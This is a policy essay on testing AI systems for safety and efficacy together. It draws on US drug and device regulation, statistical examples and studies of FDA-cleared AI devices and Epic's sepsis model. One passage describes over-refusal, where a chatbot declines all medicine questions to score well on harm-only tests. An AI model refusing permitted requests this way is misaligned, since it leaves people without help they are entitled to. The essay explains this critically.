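# Testing AI systems for safety and efficacy together, and when uncertainty about their performance is acceptable

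## Why an AI system's benefits and harms have to be tested together

Hospitals, schools, transport companies and individuals use artificial intelligence (AI) for jobs in which a mistake can hurt someone. Anyone deciding whether to approve such a system for sale or buy it has to ask whether it works, whether it does harm, and how certain the evidence is on both. US law has required the benefits and harms of new medicines to be assessed together since 1962. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that approves medicines for sale, requires evidence on both from the maker and weighs one against the other. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, is the best-known case for applying this approach to AI. The institute, a New York policy research group and persistent critic of the large technology companies, argues that AI policymakers focus mostly on risk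 and too little on whether systems work, and that nobody can judge either without the other.

The recurring terms in this subject can be illustrated with software that monitors hospital patients' records and sounds an alarm when a patient seems to be falling dangerously ill. Its *intended use* is the purpose, users and setting that the maker claims for it, such as warning nurses on adult wards. Its *efficacy* is whether it achieves that purpose under test conditions. Its *effectiveness* is whether it still does so in ordinary use, such as on a short-staffed night when half the records are out of date. (US medical device law uses "effectiveness" more loosely, to mean that a device works.) Its *safety* is how rarely and how mildly it harms patients or anyone else when staff use it as intended or in ways the maker could have foreseen. Testers also need a *comparator* to measure the alarm against,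 such as nurses working without it, an older alarm, or no monitoring at all. A *benefit-risk judgement* is a single decision that weighs the likely benefits against the likely harms, including the remaining uncertainty about both.

### How US drug law came to ask both questions

Until 1938 an American company could sell a medicine without showing that it was safe. The federal law of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded drugs, but officials had to prove that a label was false and misleading before they could take the product off the market, as Meadows (2006) recounts in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*.

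Sulfanilamide treated streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937, according to the FDA's account, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, which is chemically related to antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance and found it satisfactory, and the company began production at once. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children. (Meadows counts 107 deaths; a medical history, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, counts 105.) No rule had required the company to test for toxicity. The 1938 Act required makers to apply to the FDA with evidence of safety before selling a new drug, though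 the application took effect automatically if the agency did not act in time.

US law began requiring proof of a drug's efficacy in 1962. From 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on drug companies that, in the view of his witnesses, sold new products of doubtful value at high prices. His bill might well have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the US market because its maker had not tested it adequately. As the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) points out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, she did so under the safety law of 1938. The disaster was therefore a poor argument for a new efficacy rule, but it gave Congress the occasion to pass one. *Public Law 87-781* (U.S. Congress, 1962) required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, defined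 as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The evidence had to show that the drug would have its claimed effect under the conditions of use on its label, which ties efficacy to the use and the patients its maker intends.

### AI Now's argument

AI Now's report grew out of a meeting of former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists on whether the United States needs an "FDA for AI". The group did not try to reach a consensus, but many participants concluded that the country does not need one, at least in that exact form. AI Now's narrower conclusion was about evidence. Every AI system carries some potential for harm, so regulators need clear evidence of specific benefits to judge whether they outweigh it. AI Now says this evidence is missing because policymakers have concentrated on risk and largely left unchallenged the claim that the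 technology works. It therefore wants developers to explain how a system works, what problem it addresses, what benefits it offers and where it fails. It also wants regulators to count benefits to society and to avoid treating profit or growth as the main measure of whether a system works.

AI Now is particularly critical of red teaming, in which people chosen by the developer attack a system to find its weak points. It objects that red teaming looks only at risk, lets the company choose the measures, and cannot show that the product does anything useful. Proposals from people who admire the FDA show the same imbalance. *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, by the physician Javorsky, praises the 1962 efficacy requirement but would require developers of the most powerful AI models to prove only that the models are safe.

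AI Now admits that AI is harder to test than a drug. A drug trial has an endpoint, an outcome that the FDA and the company agree on before the trial starts, such as a fall in blood pressure. An AI system may do well in a controlled test but badly in a workplace with different people, records and routines, and it may change with every update. Makers of general-purpose models often make no claims specific enough to check, and AI Now doubts that drug-style approval suits these models.

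AI Now concedes that in some settings "it's sufficient to know that an AI system works well enough". Other settings may call for high confidence both that the system works and that it will not injure particular users or society at large. AI Now argues that unless safety and efficacy are tested "in tandem", nobody has the information to decide how much uncertainty to accept. This seems right, but the report offers no rule for telling the two kinds of setting apart. It also relies on analogy and expert discussion, without working through the evaluation of any particular AI product. The claim that safety and efficacy depend on each other needs more support than the example of the FDA.

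### Four reasons for testing both together

A product that fails to work can injure the people who rely on it. Between 1912 and 1938, federal law punished false therapeutic claims only if the government could prove intent to defraud. During that period a former shirt salesman sold Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed, as a treatment for diabetes. According to Meadows, the government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken Banbar, but the jury found for him. Such a remedy is dangerous mainly because patients go without insulin while taking it. An FDA history gives the lesson of the 1962 law as "no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective". The hospital alarm can cause the same kind of harm. If it stays silent while a patient declines, a nurse who trusts it may check on the patient less often than she would without an alarm. The patient then suffers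 the consequences of the hospital's choice of alarm. AI Now stresses this gap between the organisation that uses a system and the people it uses the system on.

A test that counts only harms rewards a system for doing nothing. A chatbot that declines all questions about medicines, for example, will never recommend a wrong dose. AI developers call this fault over-refusal, which means declining requests that the system could have handled safely, or handing them to a person. Each additional refusal either improves the score on a harm-only test or leaves it unchanged, so a developer who trains against such a test will drift towards a useless product without seeing any warning in the results. A test that counts only completed tasks, by contrast, favours a system that attempts everything, including tasks it should have left to a person.

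How much harm people should accept depends on the benefit they get. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 essay on drug regulation by the political scientist David Seidman, reports an FDA lawyer's remark that thalidomide, then only a sedative, would have been on the market if it had cured leukaemia. The FDA did approve thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with strict precautions against pregnancy. The drug was as dangerous as it had been in 1961, but it now had more important uses. Even before 1962, when the statute mentioned only safety, the FDA had found that it could not judge safety alone. George Larrick, its commissioner, testified in 1964 that a dictionary definition of safety would have forced insulin and nitroglycerin off the market, so with lifesaving drugs "we would have to consider whether a drug was effective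 in ...". Similarly, a regulator who knows that an AI system gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations cannot judge whether that rate is acceptable without also knowing how much the system helps people.

In many AI systems, a single setting changes both the benefit and the harm. The hospital alarm computes a risk score for each patient and rings when the score passes a threshold. Suppose that 50 patients out of 1,000 are ill. With a low threshold, the alarm catches 45 of them and rings falsely for 300 of the healthy patients. With a high threshold, it catches 25 and rings falsely for 40. Testers describe this trade-off using *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that the system catches, and *specificity*, the share of non-cases that it correctly does not flag. The low threshold has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of about 68 percent, while the high threshold has a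 sensitivity of 50 percent and a specificity of about 96 percent.

To choose between the settings, someone has to decide how bad a missed patient is compared with a false alarm. If *w* false alarms do as much harm as one miss, the total harm from a setting is *w* times its number of misses, plus its number of false alarms.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients caught, of 50 | 45 | 25 |
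| Ill patients missed | 5 | 25 |
| False alarms | 300 | 40 |
| Cost if a miss counts as 10 false alarms | 350 | 290 |
| Cost if a miss counts as 20 false alarms | 400 | 540 |

At *w* = 10 the high threshold is better, and at *w* = 20 the low one is. The low threshold's total harm, 5*w* + 300, equals the high threshold's, 25*w* + 40, when *w* is 13, so the choice depends on whether a missed patient is worse than 13 false alarms. We can't determine that from data about the software. It depends on how deadly the illness is, how well doctors can treat it if they are alerted early, and how much harm a false alarm does through tests, drugs and tired staff who stop paying attention to alarms. If a safety team looked only at false alarms and an efficacy team looked only at patients caught, the safety team would always pick the high threshold and the efficacy team the low one, and they would have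 no way to persuade each other.

The answer can also change with what the alarm is compared against. Suppose that nurses without any alarm spot 30 of the 50 ill patients and raise 20 false alarms. At *w* = 10 their weighted error total is 220, which is lower than the alarm's at either setting, so the hospital would do better to keep the nurses' routine than to replace it with the alarm. At *w* = 20 their total is 420, slightly higher than the low threshold's 400.

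Uncertainty in the measurements also matters, and fifty ill patients is a small sample. If the high threshold catches 25 of them, we cannot rule out, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, a true rate as high as 32 in 50. At that rate, its total at *w* = 20 would be 18 × 20 + 40 = 400, the same as the low threshold's, and the low threshold's seemingly comfortable advantage in the table would disappear. A hospital with these results therefore has reason to pay for a larger test before choosing a threshold, which it can see only because it has put benefit, harm and uncertainty on one scale.

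### The case for leaving efficacy to buyers

Many economists would accept most of this but would still limit the state to stopping companies from selling dangerous products, and let buyers find out which of the safe ones work. They argue that buyers have good reason to find out, that sellers of useless products lose customers, and that proving efficacy is slow and expensive enough to keep good products from people who need them. The Nobel laureate Gary Becker wanted Congress to drop every requirement for drugs except "a reasonable safety standard". *Quotations*, a page on an advocacy site, lists him among 35 economists who favour looser control of new drugs or devices.

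Peltzman's study of the 1962 amendments is the classic attempt to quantify this view. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs containing a single compound that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To see whether the law was responsible, Peltzman fitted a simple model to the earlier years, predicting new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the stock of existing compounds. The model predicted about 41 a year for the 1960s. He also found that the US introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

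A fall in the number of new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were worthless. Peltzman reasoned that if doctors and patients had been wasting money on useless drugs before 1962, they would have noticed within four years and demand for those drugs would have fallen. New drugs from 1960 to 1962 held on average 8.3 percent of prescriptions in their classes one year after launch, and the same share three years later. Since demand had hardly changed, he concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. He also checked this against reviews by the American Medical Association (AMA), the main US doctors' organisation, reading them as harshly towards the drugs as he could. On that reading, 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960 to 1962 were unproven or no better value than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970.

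Peltzman then estimated what consumers lost and saved in 1970. They lost $300 million to $400 million in benefits from drugs that never appeared, measured as consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. They lost about $50 million more through weaker price competition. They saved at most $100 million to $150 million on ineffective drugs, and Peltzman cut that figure by more than half because demand for the drugs with poor reviews did decline over time. The net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on the $5 billion that Americans spent on prescriptions. He warned readers to treat these numbers as orders of magnitude, and he left the law's effects on safety to a separate study.

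At Senate hearings in 1973, according to Seidman, FDA officials answered that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about level for 22 years. They denied that Americans were missing any valuable drug "known to be safe and effective", a phrase Seidman thought close to a tautology, since the FDA itself decided what was known. They refused to put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs, and asserted, without measuring either, that the benefits of regulation outweighed its costs. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, pressed Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, named two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. His claim that a lag existed gained support in 1974, when, by Seidman's account, the director of the FDA's drug bureau withdrew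 the agency's earlier denials before another Senate panel. But practolol turned out to be a poor example, because its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s after it damaged some patients' eyes.

The more serious reply is that buyers may not learn from experience whether a drug works. Peltzman's estimate of waste assumes that four years of use will expose a bad drug, but Seidman explains why they may not. Patients cannot judge the drug, so they leave the choice to a doctor. The doctor neither pays for the drug nor takes it, relies heavily on what the manufacturer says, and will "generally not learn greatly from experience" without large controlled experiments, because many patients recover or die whatever the doctor prescribes. If doctors cannot tell whether a drug works, demand for it could stay steady either way. The AMA check avoids part of this problem because experts judged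 the drugs, but it counts only what patients paid for a useless drug. It leaves out the illness that went untreated in the meantime, which was the larger part of the harm Banbar did to its customers.

A later conference abstract, *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, uses this point to explain why regulation survives. It classes new drugs as credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after using them. Only a good trial can show whether such a drug works, but good trials cost more than bad ones, so bad trials win out when nobody enforces a standard. The abstract also allows that a regulator can set the standard too high and drive up the cost of research, which is consistent with Peltzman's complaint. Javorsky, writing from the side of regulation, concedes this too. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about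 eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and she blames part of the fall on regulators' growing aversion to risk.

The drug record supports the economists' claim that proving efficacy is expensive and keeps some products off the market. It doesn't support their claim that buyers could judge efficacy more cheaply, which depends on what buyers can observe. Larrick's problem also limits the proposal, because a regulator who polices only harm still has to know a product's benefit before deciding how much harm is too much. A safety-only standard is therefore workable mainly for products that can do little damage.

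*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Raji, Kumar and colleagues, makes the fullest argument that buyers often cannot tell whether an AI system works. Raji and colleagues observe that many systems in use fail at their task, yet critics and promoters of AI alike tend to assume that the systems work and argue about ethics or misuse from there. They sort documented failures into four groups: systems that attempt a task no software could perform, such as reading criminality from a face; systems with faulty design or engineering; systems that break down only when they meet real users and conditions; and systems that never had the abilities the seller advertised. Because the paper draws on a collection of cases, it shows how AI fails but not how often. But a buyer watching a sales demonstration would have trouble detecting any of the four kinds of failure.

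Some buyers can judge an AI tool's efficacy more easily than others. A programmer who uses one to write code can run the code, see within minutes whether it works, and lose only her own time if it doesn't. She needs little help from a regulator to judge efficacy, and "works well enough" is a reasonable standard for her. A hospital that buys an AI alarm to warn of patients at risk sees which patients set it off, but doesn't automatically see the ones it missed. It also can't easily tell which patients would have recovered without a warning, and a missed warning harms a patient who had no say in the purchase.

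## How the US device regulator decides how much doubt to accept

Software that analyses a patient's records and gives doctors or nurses a specific recommendation can count as a medical device under US law. The FDA therefore has to decide whether some AI products may go on sale, usually before the evidence is complete. The main account of how it does so is its guidance *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019), which covers all kinds of devices and does not bind the agency or companies. It lists the FDA's reasons for accepting more or less uncertainty and works through numerical examples.

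### What "reasonable assurance" means

Since 1976, US law has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of the riskiest devices must give the FDA "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" before selling them. A device meets the safety standard when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It meets the effectiveness standard when it will produce "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the patients it is for.

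Device law thus includes benefit in its definition of safety, whereas Commissioner Larrick had to argue that doing so for lifesaving drugs was common sense.

The standard also leaves room for doubt because, as the FDA points out, the law requires "reasonable" rather than absolute assurance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a maker may submit any evidence it likes, but the agency relies only on "valid scientific evidence", which includes controlled trials and well-documented case histories but excludes isolated case reports and unsupported opinion. Since 1997, Congress has also required the FDA to ask for no more information than it needs. The agency must consider whether *postmarket evidence*, which companies gather while people are using a device, could replace some of the *premarket evidence* they gather before its release.

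### The ten factors

The FDA lists ten factors for deciding how much uncertainty is appropriate. It gives them no weights and doesn't always state whether a factor is a reason to accept more uncertainty or less, though this is usually clear. The hospital alarm can illustrate them.

Reviewers consider the size, likelihood and duration of a device's probable benefits, and the severity, frequency and duration of its probable risks. For both, they ask whether the device improves on what doctors already have. They can accept a rougher estimate of accuracy for an alarm that may prevent deaths than for one that saves nurses a few minutes.

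They also ask how good the evidence is for the existing options. If the hospital now relies on an older alarm that nobody tested properly, its patients face uncertainty even if the new one is rejected. They separately consider public health need, which covers the seriousness of the illness, the quality of other treatments or tests, and the share of patients who would benefit on balance. They also consider the probable benefit of earlier access, which is greatest when patients have no other option.

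Reviewers consider any available evidence of how much uncertainty patients would accept. People with an untreatable illness may gladly try a device that others would refuse. This factor is more relevant to a treatment that a patient chooses than to the alarm, which the hospital chooses for everyone on the ward.

The FDA also considers two factors that affect how much more can be learned about a device. The first is whether the company could feasibly run a large study before release, which may be impossible for a rare disease. In that case, demanding more proof could keep the device off the market indefinitely, although having few patients doesn't make the device any more likely to work. The second is whether the company can settle the remaining questions after release. Here the FDA considers both its legal power to demand a study and how likely the company is to finish one on time.

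Reviewers also judge how well warnings, labelling and similar measures would limit the harm. For example, the alarm's maker might restrict its use to the kinds of ward where the alarm has been tested. The last factor is the type of legal decision. Congress dropped the requirement to show effectiveness for devices under the humanitarian device exemption, which covers conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people a year, but the FDA must still find that probable benefit outweighs risk.

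### An example with 535, 385 or 125 patients

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows how it might accept more doubt. A company has a new device for a condition that resists current treatments. The device qualifies as a "breakthrough device", a category for promising technology for life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The FDA decides that the device should succeed in more than 70 percent of patients. The company tests it without a comparison group, and 74 percent of patients improve.

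Chance could have produced that result even if the true success rate were only 70 percent. The FDA therefore calculates a lower confidence limit, the lowest true rate that is reasonably consistent with the result, and requires it to be above 70 percent. The limit rises towards 74 percent as the study grows. It also rises if the agency requires less confidence, which allows a smaller study.

| Uncertainty accepted | Chance of passing a device with a true success rate of 70 percent | Patients needed | Evidence after release |
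|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Up to 1 in 40 | 535 | No additional study |
| Modest | Up to 1 in 20 | 385 | Modest study |
| High | Up to 1 in 5 | 125 | Extensive data, for example from a patient registry |

Accepting high uncertainty cuts the study by more than three-quarters, but it makes the FDA eight times as likely to pass a device that falls just short of the goal. By the conventional standard, a study of 125 patients would rule out only success rates below about 65 percent. The FDA notes that its figures ignore statistical power, the chance that a study will pass a device that should pass. If the true success rate is 74 percent, about half of all studies will produce a lower rate, and most of those studies would fail at these sample sizes, so a prudent company would enrol more patients than the table lists.

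In return for allowing a smaller study, the FDA can require the company to provide later data by a deadline as a condition of approval, and withdraw the approval if the company misses it. It intends to schedule a meeting of outside advisers for soon after the data are due, and to cancel the meeting if the results raise no questions. The agency admits that recruiting patients for these later studies is often difficult, since they can get the device without joining one. It therefore prefers to rely on existing registries and health records, and expects to accept the highest level of uncertainty only rarely. A 2026 proposal would take this exchange of early access for later evidence further for generative AI.

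The saving is smaller in the FDA's example of a diagnostic test, which is closer to what most medical AI does. The test has an estimated sensitivity of 95 percent, and the study must show that the true figure is at least 89 percent. Lowering the overall confidence from 95 to 90 percent reduces the number of people with the disease the study needs from 120 to 80, which reduces its total size from 600 people to 400.

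### Most AI devices take a route with less evidence

Few AI devices go through this kind of analysis. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes the three main routes to market, which require different evidence. The counts in the table come from *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026), which analysed all 1,614 entries on the agency's list of AI devices up to June 2026.

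| Route | Devices it covers | What the maker must show | AI authorisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | High risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, normally with clinical evidence | 21 |
| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no equivalent on the market | The same assurance, with the help of controls such as required tests or labelling | 40 |
| 510(k) | Low to moderate risk, with an equivalent on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to that existing device, often without clinical testing | 1,553 |

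The 510(k) route, named after a section of the federal statute, accounts for 96 percent of the list. The 2019 guidance doesn't apply to this route, and the FDA expects to weigh benefits against risks in only a limited set of 510(k) decisions. The other two routes produced 61 authorisations, some of them before 2019.

A De Novo decision can influence many later ones, because the new device becomes a *predicate*, an existing product to which later applicants claim theirs is equivalent. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts stroke teams when a scan suggests a blocked artery in the brain. Companies have since obtained 85 clearances through 510(k) in the same product category. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants had together led to 181 clearances through 510(k). If reviewers accept too much doubt about the first device of a kind, the makers of later ones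 may never have to resolve it.

Several research teams have looked for the clinical evidence behind these products. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the public files on 903 devices. They found a report of a clinical performance study for 505 (56 percent) and an explicit statement that there had been none for 218 (24 percent). The other 180 files had neither. Only 12 devices had a randomised study, in which chance determines who gets the device.

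Even fewer studies test whether patients end up healthier. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found that the FDA's summaries reported patient outcomes for 3 of 691 devices and the results of a safety assessment for 28 percent. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. In 28 of those trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health. In three, it was something that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function.

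These counts probably exaggerate the gap. A public summary can omit tests that reviewers saw in the full application. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials mainly through links on the FDA's pages, so they could easily have missed trials that began after clearance. Not every device needs a trial that measures survival, either. About a quarter of the entries on Alshahrani's list are scanners and other imaging systems, in which AI may only reduce noise in the image. But a hospital would want to know whether patients benefit from software that ranks them by how urgently they need treatment, and for most such products it cannot find out from public evidence.

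Recalls offer a rough check on whether the missing studies matter. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 903 devices as Windecker's team. Makers had recalled 7.8 percent of those without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. Hardware may explain much of that difference, since products that combined software with equipment had a recall rate of 12.1 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for software alone. After allowing for such differences, Ren's team estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported problems had a first-year recall risk of 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, but the plausible ranges around those estimates overlap almost completely.

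Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a stronger association. In their sample of 950 devices, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for those without reported validation. They adjusted for the type of company, medical specialty and year of clearance, but not for whether the product included hardware. Their finding on timing is more informative. Forty-three percent of recalls came within a year of clearance, which suggests that premarket testing could have found some of the faults. A recall also requires somebody to notice the fault, so a faulty device that is badly monitored may never be recalled.

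### What a harm-free record proves

Rare harms are especially hard to rule out, because a study may end without a single case. Suppose that every use of a tool has the same small probability *p* of causing serious harm, and that one use doesn't affect another. The probability that a single use causes no harm is 1 − *p*, so the probability that *n* uses in a row cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The *upper confidence bound* is the highest rate of harm that the results have not ruled out. At the usual 95 percent level, it is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

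(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*.

Suppose we know that a tool prevents 2 serious outcomes in every 1,000 uses, and that the harms it might cause are equally serious.

| Harm-free uses | Harm not ruled out, per 1,000 uses | Net effect in the worst case, per 1,000 uses |
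|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 more serious outcome |
| 1,500 | 2 | No difference |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 fewer serious outcome |

After 1,000 uses without harm, the tool could still be doing more harm than good. Ruling that out at this level of confidence takes more than 1,500 harm-free uses. If one harm occurs, more uses are needed, because the upper bound on the harm rate is then about 4.7/*n*. One harm in 3,000 uses would put the bound at 1.6 per 1,000, still below the benefit, but one in 1,500 would put it at 3.2. Rarer harms also require longer tests, and for driverless cars the required mileage is impractical.

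The assumptions behind the formula tend to make AI look safer than it is. If staff notice only half of the harms, the true bound is 6/*n*. Software can also repeat the same mistake on every patient with an unusual kind of record, so a thousand uses in one hospital are little evidence of the rate of harm in another with different patients. An update may also change that rate. These are good reasons for the repeated local monitoring that agency officials call for in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025).

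### Releasing now, releasing to a few, or waiting

Delaying a good tool also leads to deaths, so an unproven net benefit isn't by itself a reason to keep a tool off the market. The table compares three policies over a year for the tool with 1,000 harm-free uses, counting serious outcomes averted minus those caused. In this example, hospitals would use the tool 10,000 times a month and, for simplicity, it either does no harm or harms 3 patients per 1,000 uses.

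| Policy | If the tool is harmless | If it harms 3 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone, and withdraw it after a month if it does harm | +240 | −10 |
| Release to a tenth of users for two months, then to everyone or no one | +204 | −2 |
| Wait two months for tests away from patients, then release to everyone or no one | +200 | 0 |

The limited release adds 2,000 closely watched uses. If the tool is harmful, those uses will almost certainly reveal it. If no harm appears, the total of 3,000 uses lowers the bound to 1 per 1,000. Compared with a full release, the limited one prevents 36 fewer bad outcomes if the tool is harmless and avoids 8 net losses if it is harmful. If *q* is the probability that the tool is harmful, the limited release is better when 8*q* > 36(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 82 percent. On these figures, the hospitals should release the tool to everyone unless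 they are fairly sure it is harmful.

That conclusion depends heavily on the circumstances.

| Change to the example | Limited release is better than full release if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| An existing tool already averts 1.8 of the 2 outcomes, so delay costs little | 14% |
| Ten times as many uses, so the limited release needs only a week but a full release still runs for a month before withdrawal | 32% |
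| The harm is permanent, and counts as much as five averted outcomes | 26% |
| Ordinary use doesn't reveal the harm, so a fully released tool stays in use all year | 23% |
| The harm is both permanent and hidden | 2% |

If the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, 1,000 harm-free uses reduce the chance that the tool is harmful to about 5 percent. At that level, immediate release is better in every row except the last. The limited release is still better there because the harm is permanent and nobody would notice it in ordinary use. The exact percentages matter less than the difference between the first and last rows, because a real tool could have any rate of harm and the starting odds are a guess.

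Waiting is nearly as good as a limited release in this example, but only because the tests resolve the uncertainty. By running an alarm in the background with its warnings hidden from staff, a hospital can learn a lot, including how many ill patients the alarm misses, but not how nurses will respond to the warnings. If only real use can resolve the uncertainty, or if nobody runs the tests, patients go without the benefit during the wait and nobody learns anything from it.

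The FDA's factors cover most of this. Need, existing alternatives and earlier access indicate how much patients would lose by waiting. Severity and duration indicate whether a harm can be undone, and the factor on postmarket data covers whether the harm would be detected once the device is in use. The FDA has no separate factor for the number of people exposed, which is a weakness when a company can install the same software in hundreds of hospitals within weeks. For devices without robust evidence, Ren and colleagues suggest a controlled introduction to the market with closer monitoring, which is close to the middle policy.

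### Whether the factors constrain a decision

A reviewer could use the FDA's list of ten factors to support either approving or refusing a device. The agency sets no limit on how much doubt the factors can justify together, and it warns readers not to treat the confidence levels in its examples as policy. The list doesn't settle whether the breakthrough device needs 125 patients or 535. It falls short of the agency's stated aim in 2018, which was to make its considerations "transparent, consistent and objectively-defined", according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Considerations of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations*.

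The history of drug approval suggests that flexible exceptions tend to spread. The AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment*, part of its work on the FDA, describes four faster pathways that the agency reserves in principle for particularly innovative drugs. In 2019, 60 percent of new drugs used at least one of them, and AI Now reports limited evidence that the faster approvals gave patients much additional benefit. It also cites a 2015 government audit that found doctors and patients have little incentive to take part in studies after a drug's release. If reviewers grant exceptions freely and the later evidence doesn't arrive, the doubts they accepted as temporary remain unresolved.

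The factors constrain reviewers somewhat. Even in a sympathetic case, the law requires probable benefits to outweigh probable risks. Once the FDA and a company have agreed on a 70 percent goal and a confidence level, a study that misses the goal is hard to explain away. Reviewers have discretion mainly when setting the test, before anyone knows the result. A companion guidance from the same year gives staff a worksheet for recording their reasoning. The agency said this would "support consistent decision-making", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Reviewers who fill it in must give reasons that a colleague can question, though it sets no limit on how much doubt is acceptable.

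A single numerical limit for all devices would be a poor replacement, because in the example above the chance of harm that justifies a limited release ranges from 82 percent to 2 percent, depending on facts that differ between products. It would be more useful for the FDA to publish, with each decision, the expected benefit, the highest rate of harm that the evidence doesn't rule out, the reasons for accepting that uncertainty, and the date by which new evidence should resolve it. Outsiders could then check whether the agency treats similar devices alike. Lee and colleagues propose enforcing such a date on the 510(k) route with clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. Current records are far from allowing outsiders to compare decisions this way. For a fifth of the AI devices that Windecker and colleagues examined, the public file doesn't show whether anyone ran a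 clinical study.

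## A sepsis alarm that hospitals adopted before it was independently tested

Sepsis is an overwhelming reaction to an infection. It damages tissue and can shut down organs. At least 1.7 million American adults develop it each year, and at least 350,000 of them die during their hospital stay, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a news report from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses. Hospitals therefore want software that detects sepsis before a doctor does.

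More than half of US hospitals use patient-record software from Epic Systems, which released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model calculated a sepsis risk score from data in a patient's record, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and it could alert staff when the score was high. Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

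Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model without an FDA review. MedCity News (2026) reports that many other sepsis tools also reached hospitals without one because their makers offered them as general "clinical decision support", a category that Congress had partly exempted from device law in 2016. Hospitals also had a reason to want an alarm quickly, because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates.

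### The Michigan study

The best-known independent test came three years after the release. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the federal government's surveillance criteria, or if the patient had a diagnosis code for sepsis plus two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of organ failure, all three signs appearing within six hours of one another. In total, 2,552 stays, or 7 percent, met this definition.

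The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays (18 percent of the total). It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 percent, and missed 1,709. The other 6,128 flagged stays were false alarms, which gives a specificity of 83 percent.

Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they followed every alert, the figure would be 109, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe. (The same article mistakes the AUC of 0.63 for the share of cases the model found, which was about half that.)

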